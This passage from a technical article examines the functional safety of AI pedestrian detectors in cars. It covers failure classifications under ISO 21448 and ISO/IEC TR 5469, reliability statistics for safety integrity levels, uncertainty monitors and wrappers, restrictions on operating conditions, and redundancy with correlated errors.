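| Mattress | Systematic, once someone identifies the gap | Functional insufficiency | Systematic if the developers should have foreseen it, otherwise uncertainty-related |
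| Fog | Systematic, if a different sensor counts as the remedy | Functional insufficiency | Uncertainty-related for the detector, systematic for a car that relies on it alone |
| Wet evening | No clear fit | Functional insufficiency | Uncertainty-related |

ISO 21448 puts four of the five failures in the same category. This classification is easy to apply because nobody has to decide whether the developers were at fault, but it groups a plain labelling mistake with the failure to detect a pedestrian whom no camera could have seen. Adding a third category to the two classical ones separates those cases. However, someone then has to judge what the developers should have foreseen, and a company and its assessor may well disagree about the mattress case.

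The schemes based on sources disagree in other places:

| Failure | Model, input quality or scope | Aleatory, epistemic or ontological | Task, data or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chip | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Wheelchair users | Model | Epistemic | Data |
| Mattress | Scope | Ontological, or epistemic if the developers knew of the gap | Task if the specification omits such objects, otherwise data |
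| Fog | Input quality | Aleatory | Task |
| Wet evening | Model or input quality | Aleatory or epistemic | Model or data |

Some of these disagreements are only apparent. In the case of the wheelchair users, the error is in the model when the car is on the road, but it came from the data. Both labels are correct, though "data" is more useful to the person who has to fix the error. The fog is aleatory only as long as the camera is the only sensor. Adding another sensor could reduce the uncertainty, just as measuring body heat reduced the Bayes error of the width detector.

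The wet evening is harder, because one miss isn't enough to identify its source. If people can see the pedestrian in the same image, poor input can't be the whole explanation. Developers could then train the same network on more images from wet evenings. If it misses fewer pedestrians in new wet-evening images, a lack of data was at least part of the problem. If only a different network does better, the model was at least part of the problem. Until someone has done these experiments, any entry in the last row is a guess. The third category has an advantage here, because engineers can include the miss in an error rate before they know its source.

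### How ISO and IEC grade AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, keeps the distinction between random hardware faults and systematic faults and does not address whether a third category is needed. It extends the measures against systematic failures to suit AI, and it classifies AI by what it is used for and by how far existing standards apply to it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

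The usage level depends on the AI's influence on safety. The examples in the last column are hypothetical:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | The pedestrian detector triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network diagnoses a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool helps to write the braking software |
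| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool suggests scenes for testing |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner avoids crowded streets, so the emergency brake has to act less often |
| D | No effect on the safety function, because of strict separation | A voice assistant runs in isolation |

The technology class depends on the available methods. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can achieve the necessary reduction in risk. In Class III, no known set of methods can. Parts of the same system can belong to different classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

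A component's class and usage level together indicate how to handle it. Class I components at any usage level, and all components at level D, can follow the existing standards. A Class II pedestrian detector at level A1 needs additional requirements suited to its role. For a Class III detector, the only solution the report offers is to separate it so strictly from the safety function that it falls to level D. A component's class can change as methods improve, so Class III does not mean that its failures are inherent.

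These grades help engineers decide how much scrutiny an AI component needs, but they don't explain any particular error. All five failures could occur in one Class II detector at level A1. ISO's specification for road vehicles does not use the grades explicitly, but it notes that some AI needs nothing beyond ISO 26262, which corresponds to Class I.

Ladkin criticised the report in 2024 for describing AI too narrowly. The text Ladkin quotes divides an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which queries the model, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, one of the earliest uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. After an airliner lost all its normal flight controls in 1989, NASA built a system that let pilots steer an MD-11 by engine thrust alone. A neural network translated the pilots' usual control movements into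 thrust commands and kept learning during flight. Such a network issues commands rather than answering queries, and the aircraft's safety depends directly on it. Ladkin also objected that the report defined neither "model" nor "algorithm".

Part of this criticism no longer applies, because the published text differs from the one Ladkin quotes. It defines "AI model", replaces the distinction between model and algorithm with one between a model and its parameters, and states that safety depends on both. But the table of usage levels supports Ladkin's conclusion about adaptive control. Levels A1 to C cover only AI that has finished learning before it enters service. Only level D allows learning during use, and there the AI can't affect safety, so no level covers the network in the MD-11.

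Ladkin proposes assessing a model by its precision, accuracy and traceability. A model is precise if the questions put to it have definite answers, accurate if its answers match reality, and traceable if it can produce the reasoning behind them. A pedestrian detector can't be fully precise, because no exact rule determines when a shape in an image counts as a person, but it can still be accurate. In Ladkin's view, engineers need to know which questions the system will use the model to answer and whether they can argue that it answers those accurately. This approach needs no new category of failure, but it does require a way to estimate risk from accuracy, which Ladkin leaves open.

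TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, so no company can fail to comply with it. ISO and IEC have since begun work on two technical specifications, which can contain requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers the same subject as TR 5469, functional safety and AI systems, and ISO/IEC TS 25223 covers how to quantify uncertainty in AI systems. The German rule's white paper lacks an agreed way to calculate the number that a developer hands over with a trained network, and TS 25223 could supply one.

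## Failure rates, run-time monitors and what testing can show

Safety standards limit failures per hour or per demand, while developers usually measure a network's errors per image. Converting the per-image error rate into a failure rate requires a short formula and an assumption about how errors on successive images are related. For a detector that is wrong on one image in a thousand, that assumption can change the result by 27 orders of magnitude.

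### From errors per image to failures per hour

Suppose a program receives $K$ inputs per hour and fails on each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

$$1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx Ktp \quad \text{when } Ktp \text{ is small.}$$

A pedestrian detector that examines 10 images per second receives 36,000 per hour. A limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the loosest rate in the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 3, then allows an error probability of

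$$p = \frac{10^{-7}}{36{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-12},$$

or 2.8 errors per trillion images, if every error is dangerous. Two NASA engineers made the same conversion for flight software in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started from a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight and arrived at 2.8 errors per thousand trillion inputs.

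A detector that is wrong on one image in a thousand misses the car's target by a factor of about 360 million. It may still be usable, because a single wrong image rarely causes a collision. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian only if the detector misses that person in ten successive images, which is one second of driving. The probability of such a run depends on how often one miss leads to another:

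| Probability that the next image is also a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1 in $10^{30}$ |
| 50% | 2 in a million |
| 90% | 4 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The first row is unrealistic because a person the detector misses in a dark coat is still wearing it a tenth of a second later. Developers can estimate the dependence between misses from video, but they need many long runs of misses, and a good detector produces few.

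If misses tend to last for a whole encounter, it makes more sense to count encounters than images. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) similarly suggests measuring reliability per call to an algorithm, or per mile for a car, rather than per hour. The detector in the dry city missed 36 of 10,000 pedestrians. If someone steps into the car's path once every 100 hours, and nothing else stops the car, that is $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, which is too many even for SIL 1. Meeting the limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours would mean missing no more than one pedestrian in 100,000, which is a hard target but one that engineers could conceivably test.

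### What a record without failures supports

If a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. At $\lambda = 3/n$ this probability is about 5%. After $n$ failure-free hours, one can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about $3/n$. For 99% confidence the limit is $4.6/n$.

The rule also applies to failures per demand. If a detector recognises all 10,000 of 10,000 pedestrians, the result supports a claim that its miss rate is at most 0.03%. A single miss in $n$ pedestrians raises the limit to $4.7/n$. With 36 misses in 10,000, the observed miss rate is 0.36%, and the result supports a claim of at most 0.48%.

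Supporting a claim that a system fails at most once in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours of driving without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 3.4 years to accumulate those hours, and at ten images per second their detectors would process about a trillion images.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should expect. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of $t$ more is

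$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only a 1% chance of another 99,000. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the system must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

Such strict targets are reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a critical aircraft system with a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has several such systems. But testing would take too long to demonstrate such a low rate. For the ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate that a test of one copy would take over a million years on average to produce its first failure. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years.

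Testing faster than real time helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli show that a program that receives one input per day could reach their target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. An image network can also process recordings much faster than a camera makes them, but new images with reliable labels are scarce.

Repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a military-style command and control system in which the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units between the 40th and the 130th failure. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, so nearly 12 times as much testing increased the estimated mean time to the next failure less than fourfold.

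A good development record adds only limited confidence that the next system will be reliable enough. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, and nobody had a prior opinion about the method, the same kind of reasoning gives an eleventh success a probability of 11/12, or 92%, which is far from the near-certainty that an ultra-reliable system requires.

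### How many hours each integrity level takes

Braband and Schäbe's figure of 300 million failure-free hours for SIL 4 appeared earlier. Braband and Schäbe also give 3 million hours for SIL 1. The two figures differ by a factor of 100, although the limits for the two levels differ by a factor of 1,000. The explanation is that each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and the two figures use opposite ends of it:

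| | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per hour | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| Hours needed for the loose end | 300,000 | 300 million |
| Hours needed for the strict end | 3 million | 3 billion |
| Braband and Schäbe's hours | 3 million | 300 million |

An annex to IEC 61508 uses the strict end of the band for both SIL 1 and SIL 4, according to the table reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the loose end for both. Meeting the loose end is enough to place a function in the band, so SIL 1 needs only a tenth of Braband and Schäbe's hours. On the annex's figures, SIL 4 needs ten times Braband and Schäbe's hours, so the thousand vehicles would have to drive for about 340 years instead of 34.

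The reproduced table also seems to contain a misprint. For SIL 1 it lists 460,000 hours at 99% confidence, fewer than the 3 million it lists at 95%. The pattern of the other rows implies 4.6 million.

### When the rule does not apply

The $3/n$ rule assumes that future inputs follow the same distribution as the test inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not merely similar. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating records a buyer sees contain no such combination and show no failures, but the program will stop doing its job whenever the new application produces it.

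They also require that testers detect every failure, which is hard on the road. If a detector misses a pedestrian who then stops at the kerb, there is no accident to record, so someone has to check the images to find the failure.

Daniels and Tudor object more broadly to assigning failure rates to software. A program with a counter that overflows may run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February can run for almost four years without a fault. A frozen network that processes one image at a time has no memory, so the counter example doesn't apply to it, though it could apply to the software that combines its outputs. The calendar example is relevant to the network because a car tested from March to October may have no test data from snow.

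They add that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the old data. If a network needs 3.4 years of evidence from a thousand cars, developers who retrain it every few months would replace it long before the evidence was complete.

These objections are strongest against claims of very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli accept that statistics can measure low and moderate reliability, and the miss rate of a detector that misses 36 pedestrians in 10,000 is easy to measure. But that rate is far above the target failure rate for the whole car, so something other than the network has to provide the remaining reduction.

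### An uncertainty estimate as a fault detector

One candidate is the network's own uncertainty estimate. Aravantinos and Schlicht propose treating it like the diagnostic circuits that engineers build into hardware. The developers would proceed as follows:

1. List the faults that matter for safety, such as missing a pedestrian or mistaking a car for one.
2. Choose a threshold for each fault, above which the system treats the network's answer as unreliable.
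3. Run the network on labelled test data and count how many of its errors exceed the threshold. That share is the diagnostic coverage.
4. Decide whether the errors that remain are rare enough, and design the car's response to an alarm.

This avoids the question of what an uncertainty of 0.3 means, because only the monitor's alarm matters. It also requires counting each type of fault separately. Suppose a detector makes 900 false detections and misses 100 pedestrians in a test. A monitor that catches 99% of the false detections and 60% of the misses has an overall coverage of 95%, but it fails to flag 40 of the missed pedestrians.

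If a network is wrong on one demand in 1,000 and its monitor catches 99% of the errors, one undetected error in 100,000 demands remains. That is at the strict end of the SIL 4 band for functions that act at most once a year. But suppose 1% of demands involve unfamiliar inputs, on which the network is wrong 20% of the time and the monitor catches only half of the errors:

| | Share of demands | Errors per demand | Coverage | Undetected errors per demand, overall |
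|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 0.001 | 99% | 0.00001 |
| Unfamiliar | 1% | 0.2 | 50% | 0.001 |

The unfamiliar inputs cause 99% of the undetected errors and move the system from the SIL 4 band to the SIL 2 band. The monitor detects 66% of all errors, but a test without unfamiliar inputs would show 99%. Perfecting the monitor on familiar inputs would barely reduce the undetected errors, while raising its coverage of unfamiliar inputs from 50% to 90% would cut them to about a fifth.

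Lohn made a related argument in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), a paper on integrity levels. Lohn found that well-known image and speech networks fail orders of magnitude more often than certified critical systems are allowed to, even on inputs from the same source as the training data. Lohn also found that performance declines gradually as inputs become less familiar. Real inputs therefore don't divide neatly into the table's two rows, and developers would do better to measure errors and coverage at several degrees of unfamiliarity.

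Establishing a monitor's coverage takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of errors, developers need a sample of about 300 errors, and the monitor must flag all of them. At one error per 1,000 demands, finding that many errors means labelling about 300,000 demands.

More data may not establish how well a monitor handles unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies describe collecting such inputs as paradoxical, since developers who have examples of a new object will usually want to train on them, after which the object is no longer new. Developers can hold some examples back, test the monitor on those, and extrapolate from how its performance improves as they add others to its training. But the estimate is valid only if the unfamiliar inputs they already have are representative of future ones, and nobody can test that before the system enters service.

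### Uncertainty wrappers

A network's confidence comes from the same calculation as its answer, so both may be wrong for the same reason. In 2019, Kläs and Sembach proposed the uncertainty wrapper, separate software around the network that draws on other evidence to estimate the probability that the network's answer is wrong. The wrapper attaches this estimate and leaves the answer unchanged.

In the diagram by Adler mentioned earlier, the wrapper contains a quality model, which turns the rain sensor's signal into an error rate for the network, and a scope model, which turns the satellite position into a probability that the car is where its developers intended it to be. The user sets a confidence level, for example 95%, which limits the chance that the wrapper's estimate is too low. At that level, the wrapper assigns the network's answer an uncertainty of 32%.

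For the pedestrian detector, a simple quality model could sort test images by weather and light and count the errors in each group. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 500 pedestrians in wet, dark conditions. The observed rate is 4%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 5.8%, and the wrapper uses the limit. If the scope model gives a 98% probability that the car is within its permitted area, and the wrapper counts every answer outside that area as wrong, the total uncertainty is

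$$1 - 0.98 \times (1 - 0.058) = 7.7\%.$$

An assessor can check each number in this calculation against test data, which is much harder with a softmax output. Small samples also lead to larger estimates, as they should. With two misses in 50 pedestrians, the observed rate would still be 4%, but the limit would be about 12%.

However, the 5.8% is only an average, like the confidence of the detector that mixed day and night images. The wrapper reports the same uncertainty for people in dark and light coats unless its designers thought to include clothing and had a way to measure it. The wrapper also can't recognise a fallen mattress on a permitted road on a dry afternoon, because neither model has any information about it.

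### Restricting the operating conditions

Developers can also forbid the use of a network in the conditions where it does worst. In the rainy city described earlier, the detector misses 1.39% of pedestrians, mostly in the wet and dark. If the car doesn't drive in those conditions, the rate falls to 0.27%, but the car would have met 30% of its pedestrians in them.

The gain depends on the car recognising the forbidden conditions. If it fails to recognise them for a tenth of the pedestrians it would meet in the wet and dark, its miss rate is 0.42%. The National Academies warn that a detector for the edge of the operating domain makes its own errors if it relies on a learned component. They advise collecting examples of all the ways a system could leave its domain, so that the examples surround the domain. They also advise having a separate team collect the test data.

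Simple instruments can do part of this job if developers write the limits as numbers. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, do this for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, trace the events that could lead to it, and link each event to conditions the car can measure. They grade fog by visibility on a five-level scale, where the worst level is below 60 metres, and count rain as heavy from 0.77 centimetres per hour. A probabilistic model uses these measurements to update the estimated safety of the object detector as the car drives.

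They also let a learning algorithm refine the limits from simulated drives. People need to review such rules because they can contradict each other. One published rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h under certain conditions of light and fog. Another permits speeds above about 57 km/h under the same conditions, provided the rain is not too heavy. A car travelling at 60 km/h in that light and fog, without rain, would be both inside and outside its permitted domain.

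Restricting the operating conditions also makes testing more informative, because a narrower range is easier to sample well. In the earlier table of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, reducing the unfamiliar share from 1% to 0.1% would cut the undetected errors to about a tenth without changing the network or its monitor. Hodge and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar share has to stay low in service, so a safety case needs evidence both from development and from monitoring throughout the system's life.

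### Back-up functions, limits and voting

An alarm reduces risk only if the car can respond safely. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, describes three ways to arrange a system around a learned component. Egawa and Mariani (2022) present them in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, based on a late draft of the report.

The first is a back-up function built without AI, which takes over when a monitor detects an unsafe condition. It may perform worse than the network or simply stop the machine. For the car, it might be a controller that slows the car whenever the detector's uncertainty is high. The back-up helps only if the monitor triggers it. On the wet evening, the detector had a confidence of 0.96 in "background", so a monitor that flags confidence below 0.90 would not have done so. If the back-up itself fails one in 100 of the times it is needed, the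 overall failure rate roughly doubles from the one undetected error per 100,000 demands that remained with 99% coverage.

The second is a supervisor that restricts the network to a safe set of actions. For example, it might keep the car slow enough to stop within the distance that a radar shows to be clear. This works even when the network is confidently wrong, because the limit always applies and does not depend on detecting the error. It can also protect against an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, if the radar registers it. Braband and Schäbe recommend a similar arrangement, in which a simple conventional system with the required SIL checks every dangerous decision and blocks it if necessary. The drawbacks are that the car drives more slowly and that the supervisor must be able to calculate the limit without the network.

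The third is redundancy, in which several learned components perform the same task and a voter combines their outputs. The draft reserves it for cases where neither a back-up nor a safe set of actions is available. This restriction makes sense because redundancy depends on an assumption that is very hard to verify.

The right response can also be to gather more information. The National Academies give the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night, and keep well away from anything new that looks able to move.

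### Networks that fail together

Butler and Finelli show how much depends on independence. Suppose three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails when at least two of them fail together. If the versions fail independently, the probability of this is about

$$3p^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

per input. At one input per second, the system has a probability of failure of about $10^{-8}$ in an hour. Without independence, the same three versions could give any probability from zero to about 1%.

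Testing can refute independence much more easily than establish it. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failures were one in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably reveal none. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

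In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Daniels and Tudor report that Hatton, using the same data, later found that a vote among three versions reduced failures by a factor of between five and nine on average. With independent failures at the same average rate, the factor would have been nearly 500.

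Programmers may make similar mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini note that versions would fail together even if their developers had nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, the detector in the dry city misses far more pedestrians in the wet and dark than in dry daylight. Suppose a second detector has the same miss rates, and the two fail independently within each condition. Multiplying their overall miss rates suggests 1.3 joint misses per 100,000 pedestrians. Multiplying the rates within each condition and then averaging over the conditions gives 8.5, almost seven times as many, because most of the joint misses happen in the wet and dark.

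Networks trained on the same data have further reasons to fail together, and the ensembles that Jiménez and colleagues tested did share their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies. If this also holds for image networks, replacing two detectors with better ones could reduce the errors of each but make the remaining errors harder to catch by voting.

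The draft of TR 5469 lists ways to make redundant components differ more from each other. Developers can vary the team that builds each component, the labelling rules, the training data, the formulation of the problem, the kind of AI, or the sensors. Of these, only using different sensors helps when fog hides a pedestrian from the camera.

Voters also need a rule for when detectors disagree. A car that brakes when either of two detectors reports a pedestrian will miss fewer people but have more false alarms than one that brakes only when both do. Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest that uncertainty estimates could help settle such disagreements, though a confident detector that was wrong would then override a less confident one that was right.

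### Monitors on moving vehicles

Most tests of monitors use collections of photographs, but a few use moving vehicles. In 2026, Mao and colleagues tested a small physical car that adjusted its confidence estimates according to how unusual the situation looked. This adjustment improved results under real faults, although they had trained it only on artificially altered images, without examples of those faults.

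The correction depends on two assumptions that could fail elsewhere. Worse faults must look at least as unusual as milder ones, and two faults that look equally unusual must be about equally dangerous. The second could fail for a mattress and a sheet of newspaper on a road, which might look equally unusual but are not equally dangerous.

Detection can also come too late, because a steering fault shows up in the images only once the car has drifted. On a track there may still be time to react, but at motorway speed a car travels about 30 metres each second. Mao and colleagues detected faults in the controls directly with the help of a second score, based on the steering commands and the predicted motion.

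In an earlier study, Mao and colleagues tested predictions further ahead on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole-balancing task and the same type of small physical car. Letting the safety evaluator adapt to changed images kept its accuracy high and substantially lowered its false-positive rate. Over a long horizon, predicting a well-calibrated probability of staying safe was also easier than giving a definite yes or no. A braking system needs a yes or no, so its designers still have to choose a threshold and measure which unsafe cases it misses.

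Calibration error doesn't provide that measurement. The 2026 car's average error of 11.6% doesn't show how many dangerous situations a given threshold would catch, or how often the car would stop unnecessarily. Trials on a small track also don't show how often a road car will meet something unfamiliar, which the earlier calculation showed can matter more than everything else. The National Academies therefore want developers to keep collecting unfamiliar inputs after release, retrain the network on them and adjust the car's behaviour accordingly. Each round makes some unfamiliar inputs familiar, but it also produces a new network, whose count of failure-free hours starts again at zero.
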